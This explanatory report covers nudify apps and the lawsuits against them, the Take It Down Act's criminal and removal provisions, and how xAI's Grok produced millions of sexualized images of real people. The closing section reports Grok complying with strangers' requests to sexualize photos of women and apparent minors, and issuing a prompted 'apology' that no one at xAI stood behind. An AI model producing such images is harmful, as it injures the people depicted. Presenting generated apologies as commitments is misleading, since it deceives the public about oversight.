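# Ashley Belanger's reporting on AI-generated nonconsensual imagery and the Take It Down Act

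## Belanger's coverage and the apps that make fake nudes

Ashley Belanger, a senior policy reporter at the technology news site Ars Technica, has covered AI tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake sexual images. She has also covered the Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law that requires platforms to remove such images on request, and the dispute over who is responsible for images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. This report cites her articles only by headline and date. Its facts come from court papers, official documents and other outlets' reporting on the same events.

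Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of an identifiable person, real or fake, that someone shares without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, including some imagery made or altered by AI. A deepfake is a realistic image, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI. A nudify app is an app or website that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, which is a deepfake. The fake nude becomes NCII once somebody shares it without consent, and it may be CSAM if the person in the photo is a child.

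### How a nudify service makes its money

In August 2024 Belanger published "Popular AI 'nudify' sites sued amid shocking rise in victims globally". David Chiu, the elected city attorney of San Francisco, had sued the operators of 16 heavily used websites. His *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* also describes the trade in some detail.

Operators of these sites usually start from someone else's model. Several companies have released open-source image generators, which anyone can download, alter and train further on their own choice of pictures. People have trained copies on pornography and, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney sues most-visited websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2024), on CSAM as well. The altered model keeps the face in an uploaded photo and replaces the clothed body with an invented nude one. If the original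 developer later adds safeguards, they apply only to the new release, and older versions and altered copies continue to circulate.

Otherwise, the sites operate like ordinary web businesses. The customer signs in, often with an existing Google or Discord account, uploads a photo, and gets one or two free pictures or a blurred one. After that, the site sells credits. The city lists PayPal, Apple Pay, Cash App, bank cards and cryptocurrency as ways to pay, but it alleges much of this on "information and belief", meaning it has reason to think so but has not yet proved it. Several of the sites told users to get consent from the person in the photo. None of them checked, the city alleges, and one advertised itself as a way to get nude pictures of a woman without "wasting time" on dates.

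Nudify operators may be anonymous and abroad, but they rely on known, domestic companies for logins, payments, web hosting and domain registration and, more recently, for app distribution and advertising. In much of the litigation since 2024, plaintiffs have been trying to find out which of the businesses involved a court can reach.

### San Francisco's suit and what it achieved

Before 2024, the authorities had mostly pursued the users. O'Brien and Hadero (2024) reported in *Boys are taking images of female classmates and using AI to deepfake* that a juvenile court in the Spanish town of Almendralejo gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation over fake nudes of their classmates, while the tool they had used stayed online. It is hard for victims to sue a site themselves because the finished images carry no mark linking them to the website that made them, as Yvonne Meré, Chiu's chief deputy,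 explained in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024).

A city attorney can sue without a victim who can trace her picture. Chiu sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business act or practice". The word "unlawful" lets the city treat a breach of other statutes as unfair competition. The city invokes California's civil and criminal provisions on creating or distributing sexual images without consent, and a federal statute on disclosing intimate images, against all eleven operators. It also invokes state and federal obscenity and child pornography laws against the seven whose sites allegedly accepted photos of children. In each claim, the city alleges that the operator broke the law or aided and abetted customers who broke it.

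Most coverage repeated the figure of "over 200 million" visits in the first six months of 2024. The site-by-site numbers in the complaint add up to roughly 220 million, from about 134,000 for the smallest site to more than 32 million for the largest. One person may account for dozens of visits, and many visitors presumably never uploaded anything, so the total gives some indication of demand but very little of how many women and girls are in the pictures.

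The city asked for a penalty of $2,500 per violation and an order closing the sites. It also asked the court to bind the registrars, hosts, payment processors and login providers once they had notice of the order, which may matter more than the penalties. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University told O'Brien and Hadero that Chiu would have a hard time suing defendants abroad. But she said he might win by default if they ignored him, and that orders against the supporting companies could then shut down the sites.

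Events have roughly followed that forecast. In March 2025 the city amended its complaint to name operators it had previously been unable to identify. On May 30, 2025, the court approved a settlement in which Briver LLC, a New Mexico company, agreed to pay $100,000 and never again run such a site, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). That sum equals 40 violations at $2,500 each; Briver's two sites had drawn about 5.5 million visits in six months. In an interview for Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), Chiu said that by February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, expected default judgments against at least three more, and was still trying to serve another. He said eleven of the original sites had shut down,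 "at least in California".

That qualifier matters a lot because a site that blocks Californian visitors can still operate elsewhere. Operators also change web addresses. According to the original complaint, one moved its "undress" feature to a new address in May 2024 and assured customers that functions and prices would stay the same. Settlements and defaults are useful, but they don't test the city's reading of the law against a defendant who contests it.

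### A teenager against ClothOff

In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey tried the same approach, but as a private plaintiff. She says that in 2023 a classmate used ClothOff, a nudify service, to turn an Instagram photo of her at the beach into a fake nude. Her case avoids the tracing problem because she says she knows which tool the classmate used. She had already sued over the classmate's conduct. Her lawyer, Shane Vogt, told Indicator, a publication on digital deception, that the child pornography claims in that case led people to invoke their Fifth Amendment right to stay silent, which made it very hard to learn anything.

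The new complaint names a company registered in the British Virgin Islands and two people in Belarus. As with San Francisco's foreign defendants, the first obstacle is serving them. Vogt thinks existing law, including product liability, is enough. ClothOff replied that making CSAM with its service is "technically impossible" and that it blocks images of minors and of people who have not consented. That is hard to reconcile with the plaintiff's account. If the case reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, it could show whether several other nudify sites run on ClothOff's software, as the complaint alleges.

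### Advertisers and app stores

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also sued. In June 2025 it took the company behind CrushAI, a group of nudify apps, to court to stop it from advertising on Meta's platforms. In a letter to Meta dated September 9, 2026, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Chiu (2026) cited research by the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that had found 332 paid ads on Facebook and Instagram containing apparent AI-generated CSAM. Of these, 298 led to AI image or video apps, and the researchers confirmed that 182 led to apps that could undress people or put them into sex videos. The researchers reported 129 ads that were still running, and Meta replied that 73 of them broke none of its rules. After earlier reporting, Meta had said that many such ads predated its new detection technology, but Chiu's office noted that hundreds more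 had run since.

Scrutiny of the app stores is more recent. In August 2024 O'Brien and Hadero reported that the services in the San Francisco case were unavailable in phone app stores. But by January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project had counted 55 nudify apps in Apple's store and 47 in Google's, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). In May a coalition of 55 civil society groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC (2026), urged state attorneys general to act against both companies.

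Chiu acted first, sending Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters on July 16, 2026 about 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Most advertised themselves as face-swapping tools. TechSpot reported that he accused the companies of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps, processing the payments and taking a cut. He gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply. He emphasized payments because Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post, has often protected app stores as mere distributors. He argues that a company that sells credits for the apps does more than distribute them. He can also rely on a 2025 California law that extends liability to those who facilitate sexual deepfakes, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. No court has yet ruled on whether his argument works against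 an app store.

The first response was quick but partial. Google said it had already deleted hundreds of apps with nudify features for breaking its store's policies, Malwarebytes reported. Apple told MacRumors (2026) that it had removed three of the eight apps in its store and was in contact with the developers of four others over policy violations, which leaves one unexplained. Malwarebytes subtracted Apple's three removals and reported that ten of the 13 apps were still available on July 21.

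The deadline passed on August 13, and by early December no suit by the city against either company had come to light. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*, reports that Apple rewrote its review guidelines in mid-October. The new rules require apps to actively prevent and remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, and developers who hide a nudify function until after approval risk expulsion from Apple's developer programme. Apple acknowledged that it had prohibited such apps all along. The software developer Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, concludes that stricter wording does little if reviewers cannot catch an app that changes after they approve it. He quotes a WIRED investigation from early November that found a network of more than 400 linked apps and domains, many posing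 as everyday services such as language lessons, with ads leading to both stores and payment through Apple and Google Pay.

On December 3, in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, Sherman (2026) was still calling on attorneys general to act. She is an advocate, the campaign director at the group that led the May coalition, but WIRED's findings support her main point that the apps did not go away.

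### What the numbers count

In a survey that UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, commissioned in 11 countries, 1.2 million children said they had been the target of a deepfake nude, according to Mantzarlis. This number must be a projection from samples to whole populations, since no survey interviews a million children, and it carries the error of those samples. In the worst-affected countries, the rate was one child in 25, or about one per classroom. The survey also misses children who don't know that a fake of them exists, such as one shared in a group chat they have never seen, and those who are unwilling to disclose it.

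The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, both publish counts of CSAM, but neither organisation's total is a number of children. In the United States, online services must report apparent child exploitation to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they have actual knowledge of it, so an NCMEC figure for AI-related material is a number of reports. It can rise because more images exist or because one large company has started to look harder. It is too low when companies mislabel what they find. The Tech Transparency Project found that the company had filed 113 of the Meta ads under adult-content or generic violations, with no mention of children. The Internet Watch Foundation counts images, videos and web pages that its own analysts have examined and judged criminal under UK law. Each item in its count is therefore more certain, but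 the total depends on where the analysts search.

Revenue and download figures are worse guides. In April 2026 the Tech Transparency Project estimated that the apps in its dataset had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, but those totals also cover people who installed face-swapping apps for harmless purposes. Sherman cites a later figure of $3.9 billion, more than thirty times the earlier revenue estimate, which counts Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, as a nudify app.

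### When a synthetic image of a minor is illegal

Whether AI-generated sexual imagery of children is illegal under U.S. law depends on whether it shows an identifiable real child, whether it is obscene, and what the defendant did with it. Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, put it more simply in 2024, saying "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM" when the Department of Justice announced the arrest of a Wisconsin man, Steven Anderegg.

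Federal law is strictest when an image involves a real child. One of the provisions San Francisco invokes, 18 U.S.C. § 2252A(a)(7), covers child pornography made by adapting or modifying a picture of an identifiable minor. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the government cannot ban an image involving no real child merely because it looks like child pornography. The government can still ban obscenity, which roughly means material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value. A separate statute, § 1466A, therefore forbids obscene depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct, even if no photograph is involved. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to review a man's conviction under that statute over a hand-drawn cartoon.

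Prosecutors said Anderegg had used Stable Diffusion, an open image model, to make thousands of realistic images of young children, and charged him with producing, distributing and possessing them and with sending some to a minor. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, a 1969 decision that protects the private possession of obscene material at home, The Independent reported. On August 25, 2026, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit unanimously agreed with him, holding that the First Amendment protects home possession of AI-generated CSAM that depicts no particular child, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*. The decision upheld the dismissal of the possession charge alone, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *U.S. v. Anderegg* (2026), so it does not protect people who distribute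 such images. One judge wrote separately that precedent compelled the result but that courts could use new guidance from the Supreme Court, Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026) noted. Such guidance would probably help, because the trial court in another prosecution, of a man named Cody Prater, had ruled that the Constitution does not protect possessing or receiving obscene AI-generated CSAM, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

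Anderegg's protection does not cover a nudified school photo, because the image is made from a photo of a particular child. But a court might find that a fake nude in an ordinary pose is not explicit enough to fall under federal child pornography law, which covers "sexually explicit conduct", including the lascivious display of a child's genitals. The Take It Down Act closes part of that gap by making it a crime to publish certain fake nudes of minors.

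## What the Take It Down Act requires and what its critics fear

In May 2025 Belanger published "Trump to sign law forcing platforms to remove revenge porn in 48 hours". The bill had moved through Congress quickly for a law about online speech. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, introduced it after teenagers and their families told congressional committees about fake nudes that classmates had made. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, delayed it because he thought some of its language was vague and its criminal penalties might be too broad. He relented under public pressure, as Beck recounts in *Fake Images and Real Victims*. The Senate passed the bill in February 2025 by unanimous consent, meaning no senator objected. The House followed on April 28 by 409 votes to 2, according to Legisletter's *S. 146*, and President Trump signed it on May 19.

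The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), and that provision took effect the day the act was signed. The act also requires covered platforms, roughly the websites and apps where users post content, to remove NCII when the person in it asks. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a removal process. Congress defined the crime narrowly, requiring prosecutors to prove several things, but wrote the removal rule much more broadly. Most of the criticism concerns the removal rule.

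### What counts as a crime

A prosecutor must prove that the defendant used an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person. The other requirements for a conviction depend on that person's age, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal summary for members of Congress.

If the image shows an adult, the defendant must have intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. The crime does not cover anything the person voluntarily exposed in public or in a commercial setting, or an image that is a matter of public concern. For a deepfake, which the Act calls a "digital forgery", the prosecutor must also show that the person did not consent to publication. For a real image, the prosecutor must show that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect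 privacy when someone took or obtained it.

When the image shows a minor, the prosecutor must show that the defendant meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Consent and public concern are not part of the test. A fake nude of a classmate would often meet it, even if the pose is too ordinary to count as child pornography under federal law. The Act leaves images that violate certain child exploitation laws to be prosecuted under those laws.

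Publishing an image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, and publishing one of a minor up to three. Threatening to publish a real image carries the same maximums. Threatening to publish a deepfake carries up to 18 months if it depicts an adult and up to 30 months if it depicts a minor. The Act exempts people who publish nude images of themselves, as well as good-faith disclosures to the police or for legitimate medical, scientific or educational purposes.

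The crime is publishing an image or threatening to publish it, so someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it does not commit it. Congress did not define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending the picture to one other person counts. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court using the dictionary definition, "to make generally known", might find that a single direct message falls outside the Act. But one federal court, interpreting another section of the same communications statute, treated Twitter's direct messages as publishing. If a judge finds the word ambiguous, a rule of interpretation called lenity favours the defendant. This could matter a great deal in schools, where a boy may send a picture to one friend at a time.

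### What a platform must do

A covered platform is a website, app or online service that serves the public and mainly provides a forum for content from its users. A site that publishes or hosts NCII as a regular part of its business also counts, whoever supplies the pictures. The Act excludes email, broadband providers, and sites that mostly offer material they have chosen themselves, with comments or chat as a side feature. The last exclusion would normally cover a newspaper's website. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces the removal rule, includes messaging and gaming services among the covered platforms in its guide for businesses.

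The person in the image, or an authorised representative, must make the request in writing. A valid request has four parts:

- enough information to identify the image and find it on the platform;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the publication is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform check this;
- a signature;
- contact details.

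The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. In the same period it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies". In its May 19 announcement, the FTC (2026) leaves out "reasonable efforts" and tells platforms to remove known identical copies, which sounds stricter than the statute. It is also unclear how hard a platform must look before it "knows" of a copy.

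Platforms are not liable for removing a picture in good faith because its publication appeared unlawful, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. A platform that fails to comply reasonably with the removal rule faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The rule also covers nonprofit organisations, which the agency usually cannot pursue.

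There is also some doubt about whether the removal rule covers deepfakes. The criminal part of the Act distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court could infer from this that Congress meant to leave deepfakes out of the removal part. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so the better reading seems to be that the rule covers deepfakes. The FTC reads it that way and tells platforms that the rule covers images "real or fake".

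### An honest request and a false one

Suppose that on Monday at 9 a.m. a woman finds a fake nude of herself, made from her profile photo, on an image-sharing site. The site must explain its removal process in plain language, so she should be able to find the form. She pastes in the link, writes that the picture is fake and that she never agreed to its publication, adds her email address and signs. She does not have to know who made it or prove harm or intent.

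The site now has until Wednesday at 9 a.m. An employee checks that the request is complete, opens the link, compares the face with any photo she has supplied and deletes the post. The site then searches for identical files and deletes those too. The FTC recommends giving each request a number so people can track it. If the site hasn't acted by Wednesday, she can report it at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, and the agency decides whether to investigate. Any civil penalty would go to the government, but she may be able to sue the person who posted the picture under a 2022 federal law on intimate images. Courts have not settled whether that law covers fakes.

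Suppose a photographer posts a nude portrait on the same site, with a release signed by the model. A stranger who dislikes the picture writes to the site, posing as the model's authorised representative. He links to the portrait, claims that she never consented, and signs a name. This request has the same four parts as the honest one.

The site can reject an incomplete request, write to the contact address, ask for proof that the stranger represents the model, or ask the photographer for the release. But the only check the Act requires is whether the request is valid, and the 48 hours keep running while the site waits for answers. The site also does not have to warn the photographer or give him a way to appeal. Unlike the system for removal requests in US copyright law, the Take It Down Act does not provide for a counter-notice from the person who posted the material, or for damages against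 people who knowingly misrepresent a claim.

The site has an incentive to remove the portrait. Suppose its employee is 99 percent sure that the portrait is lawful. If the FTC caught and fully penalised every mistake, keeping it would carry an expected penalty of about $531, or 1 percent of $53,088. Deleting it would cost the site almost nothing, because the Act protects good-faith removals. In reality, the FTC will not catch every mistake, and a site that investigated carefully could argue that it had complied reasonably. A small site without lawyers may still delete the portrait to avoid the risk of a penalty.

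### The civil liberties objections

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the bill on these grounds in April 2025. It had earlier written to the Senate with eleven other organisations, including two technology policy groups, Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy and Technology. EFF argued that Congress should enforce and improve existing laws, and in its review of 2025 it counted 48 states with specific laws against distributing NCII. But those laws mostly help against the person who posted an image, and some have gaps. Ohio, where prosecutors won the first conviction under the Act, has no law specifically on deepfakes.

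EFF says that the removal rule applies to "potentially any images involving intimate or sexual content". This overstates the rule, which covers intimate images of an identifiable person published without consent. But EFF is right that the rule lacks most of the limits the Act places on the crime. A photo of a politician who undressed at a public event may be legal to publish, yet he could ask a platform to remove it. The case for a broader rule is that removal only takes down a picture, while a conviction can send the poster to prison, and that no victim can prove a stranger's intentions in two days. That is a good reason to drop the requirement of harm, but a much weaker one to drop the exception for matters of public concern, which protects the pictures that powerful people would most like removed.

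Supporters can point to the signature, the statement of good faith and the word "valid" as safeguards against false requests. They also put more weight on speed. At the signing, Cruz said that "Big Tech will no longer be allowed to turn a blind eye", according to the White House's *ICYMI* (2025), and a victim has an interest in getting a picture removed before her classmates or colleagues copy it. But Congress could have let the poster object after removal, or penalised people who knowingly lie in a request, without extending the 48-hour deadline.

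EFF also expects platforms to rely on automated filters, which often flag lawful commentary and news reporting. How serious this is depends on the kind of filter. Platforms can find identical copies with hashing software, which turns a file into a short fingerprint and looks for other files with the same one. It doesn't need to classify a picture as sexual or consensual, and it will rarely confuse two different pictures. But if the site wrongly removes the photographer's portrait, the software will remove every other copy too. Software that tries to identify new NCII would make many more errors of its own, and the Act does not require platforms to use it.

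Victims, by contrast, complain that the Act leaves most of the searching to them. The woman in the example has to find the picture before she can report it, and a request to one site doesn't remove copies on another. The site has to look only for identical copies, not cropped or recoloured versions. If someone uses a nudify app to make twenty different fakes of her, she may have to find and report all twenty. More aggressive filtering would spare her some of that work but increase the risk that sites remove lawful pictures.

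A service with end-to-end encryption cannot read its users' messages, so it may receive removal requests it cannot carry out. EFF fears that some companies would respond by abandoning encryption. Congress exempted email but not messaging, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging services as covered. A company could reply that the Act requires only reasonable compliance, that the request did not let it locate the image, or that a private message is not a publication. These arguments look fairly strong for a conversation between two people but weaker for a channel with thousands of members. Companies cannot be sure that any of them will succeed until a court or the FTC accepts one.

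Critics also fear that the FTC, which chooses its enforcement targets, could pursue platforms the administration dislikes and leave friendly ones alone. Trump added to this fear by saying he would use the law for himself. EFF's paraphrase, that he would use it to censor his critics, is an interpretation of that remark. The Act gives him no special power to remove political criticism, and the rule doesn't cover an insulting post without an intimate image. But he could, like anyone else, request the removal of a sexual deepfake of himself, including a satirical one, and a platform might be unwilling to refuse a president whose administration enforces the law.

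Shortly before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent reminder letters to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and Elon Musk's X. This is some evidence of even-handedness, but a reminder carries no penalty. The agency's choice of which companies to investigate and fine will be better evidence.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Justice Department has been the more active enforcer so far. On April 7, 2026, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nudes, and sent one victim's co-workers videos that appeared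 to show her having sex with her father. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone.

In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years, as Cole reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). The Act's maximum is two or three years for each publication offence, so most of his sentence must be for other crimes. Local police had also arrested him and warned him to stop before the Act existed. His case therefore gives little indication of what will happen to a defendant whose only offence is posting one fake nude.

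In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged two more men, whose AI-generated nudes of celebrities had drawn millions of views, as Offenhartz reported in *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026). One of them, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly published about 113 albums showing at least 50 women. Some were not famous, and he allegedly made some of the pictures from graduation photos in a high school yearbook. Beck concludes that the Act has been useful against the most prolific and persistent offenders, but that its value in smaller, more isolated cases remains unclear.

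Prosecutors can also use the Act's criminal provisions against a whole website. In June 2026 US authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of women, including politicians, journalists and athletes. It was the first domain seizure under the Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Such a seizure spares victims from reporting their pictures one by one. To get the warrant, prosecutors had to show only probable cause, far less than a conviction requires.

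The FTC has mostly issued warnings. It opened its complaint site on May 19, 2026, and the next day announced letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In its template for those letters, the FTC wrote that staff have "reason to believe" the recipient is a covered platform and has failed to comply. The agency may have trouble showing that a service is covered if it only returns a picture to the customer who ordered it, because such a service is not obviously a forum. The agency would probably have to argue that the company makes NCII available as a regular part of its business. Even if the agency won, requiring the company to remove images on request would not stop it from making new ones.

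Supporters were pleased with this start. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which had campaigned for the Act, said emphatically in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the law was being enforced. On September 23, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still asked people to report platforms that had ignored a removal request for 48 hours. By early December, no FTC case against a platform under the Act had become public.

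A defendant contesting a case under the Act would probably raise the First Amendment. The highest courts of six states have upheld their own NCII laws, most of them under strict scrutiny, which requires the government to choose the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Those rulings should help prosecutors defend the Act's criminal provision, which has similar limits. They help the FTC much less in defending the removal rule, because the state laws had no comparable requirement. A platform might also invoke Section 230, which the Act does not expressly address. The Center for Democracy and Technology considered the Act's approach to liability so novel that it was hard to predict how a court would rule.

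EFF published its warnings before platforms had to comply with the Act, so they could not document any wrongful removals under it. EFF promised to watch for removals that go too far and to press platforms to disclose what they take down. Without such disclosure, wrongful removals will be hard to count. The Act does not require a platform to tell a photographer why his portrait was removed, and he may assume that it broke the site's own rules on nudity.

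## How Grok came to produce sexualized images of real people

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photos. Platforms still had more than four months to prepare for the Take It Down Act's removal deadline. Grok has a public account on X, so a user could reply to a stranger's photo, tag that account and write "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited picture in the same thread. The woman in the photo got a notification each time, as DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, 'Censorship,' & the Collapse of Accountability*. A nudify site, by contrast, returns the fake picture to its customer, who then has to find an audience for it.

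Most people who tagged Grok did so under someone else's post. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the French nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. About 95 percent were replies, and in 97.5 percent of those, the user tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures include ordinary questions, but at least a quarter of all mentions asked for an image.

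xAI runs its model itself, unlike the developers of the open-source models behind many nudify sites, so it could have switched off image editing for everyone. DiResta and Szóka note that when Google's Gemini model produced pictures of Black and Asian Nazis, Google disabled image generation until it had fixed the problem.

### The surge and the "apology"

According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website in August 2025, and requests on X to undress people escalated through December. CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025* reported that Copyleaks, which makes AI-detection software, estimated in December that Grok was producing about one nonconsensual sexualized image per minute.

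On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to January 8, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. The timing suggests that Musk's post drew many people to the feature, although requests were already rising.

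Belanger's first article on the episode, published on January 2, was headlined "xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's 'apology'". (Dril is a pseudonymous comedian on X.) Grok had apologized for an image, posted on December 28, of two girls whose ages it estimated at 12 to 16. According to Hendrix (2026), in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, the apology included the phrase "a failure in safeguards" and a statement that xAI was reviewing the matter.

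Grok's account posted those words because a user had prompted it to. A chatbot generates text that fits the request, so asking for an apology tends to produce one, and asking for a defiant reply could have produced that instead. A company statement comes from people who know what the company is doing and can commit it to a course of action. No such person was behind Grok's text, so its sentence about a review was not evidence that anyone at xAI had started one. Kyle Orland, not Belanger, wrote Ars Technica's article on why Grok cannot apologize.

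The word "silent" in the headline was fair. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies", Hendrix reports.

### Warnings to users and instructions for Grok

X first responded publicly by warning users. On January 3 Musk wrote that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes much the same warning from X's Safety account. Belanger's headline on January 5 was "X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced". "Blames" is her interpretation, but a reasonable one, since X warned users of consequences without offering any change to Grok. "No fixes announced" was also accurate, because X announced its first restriction three days later.

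X suspended some users, and the people who typed the requests clearly bear responsibility. On January 14, Musk said he knew of no "naked underage images" from Grok and blamed "adversarial hacking". Bouchaud's evidence doesn't fit the hacking explanation well. Teenagers, mostly girls, had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests such as "depict me as a ballerina". Other users then replied with plain-language requests for sexualized versions, and Grok produced them. Musk's denial may be true of full nudity on X, but it doesn't address these pictures.

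A developer can try to stop such an image at several points. It can give the model instructions that accompany every request. Separate software can check the request and the uploaded photo, and another check can examine the finished picture before anyone sees it. Consent is difficult to establish with any of these methods, because a woman may want a picture of herself in a bikini. X could at least see whether the user asking for the edit had also posted the photo.

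Another of Belanger's January headlines was "Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have 'good intent'". The available evidence partly supports this. Hendrix cites a report in The Atlantic that xAI updated Grok's instructions in autumn 2025 to put no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. In the same context, he mentions the idea that "teenage" or "girl" does not necessarily mean underage. An instruction like that would have Grok give users the benefit of the doubt when a request is ambiguous. But this account is second-hand, and a rule about fiction does not obviously apply to a photo of a real child.

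xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December 31, is more direct evidence of the company's approach. Its "basic refusal policy" is to train and instruct models to decline requests that show "clear intent" to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm to others. A user who writes "put her in a bikini" under a child's photo has not stated any criminal intent. A safeguard that relies on stated intent could miss the request, even though the photo itself should have raised an alarm.

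Staffing may have contributed. Internal documents indicate that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who commented on the San Francisco suit, told Hendrix that the problem is also technically hard because models sometimes produce explicit images that nobody asked for. Testing for CSAM is also legally risky in the US, since a tester who succeeds has requested and now possesses an illegal image. These difficulties explain subtle failures better than they explain Grok's responses to simple, explicit requests.

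### How many images Grok made

Researchers and reporters tried to measure the surge. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed the images Grok posted over 24 hours in the week of January 5. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, scaled up the results from a random sample to all the images Grok had posted in 11 days. The New York Times reporters used two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

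| Who counted | Sample and period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% of images |
| Genevieve Oh | One 24-hour period in the week of January 5 | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images from January 1 to 7, scaled up to 4.4 million | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
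| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8, scaled up to about 4.6 million | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |

The results are closer than they look when expressed per day. Oh's rate comes to about 160,000 images, the Times estimate to 200,000 and the Center's to roughly 273,000. The Center's figure is the highest partly because it includes men and children and treats any swimwear as revealing clothing. The Times counted only women and called its estimate conservative. Oh measured a single day, and Grok's output changed so quickly that her rate doesn't represent the whole period. Bouchaud gave only a share, not a total, and most of his sample predates the surge.

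Reuters reported a much smaller count. Its journalists found 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put people in bikinis. Hendrix reports that Grok complied with about one in five, which works out to around 120 images an hour. But ten minutes is a very short sample, and the journalists looked for only one kind of edit.

The Times, the Center and Bouchaud also defined sexualized images without regard to consent. A woman's request for a bikini picture of herself would count the same as a stranger's request for one. The totals therefore cover all sexualized images, of which a smaller but unknown number were nonconsensual. Even so, the scale was unusual. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues, though videos and still images are not directly comparable.

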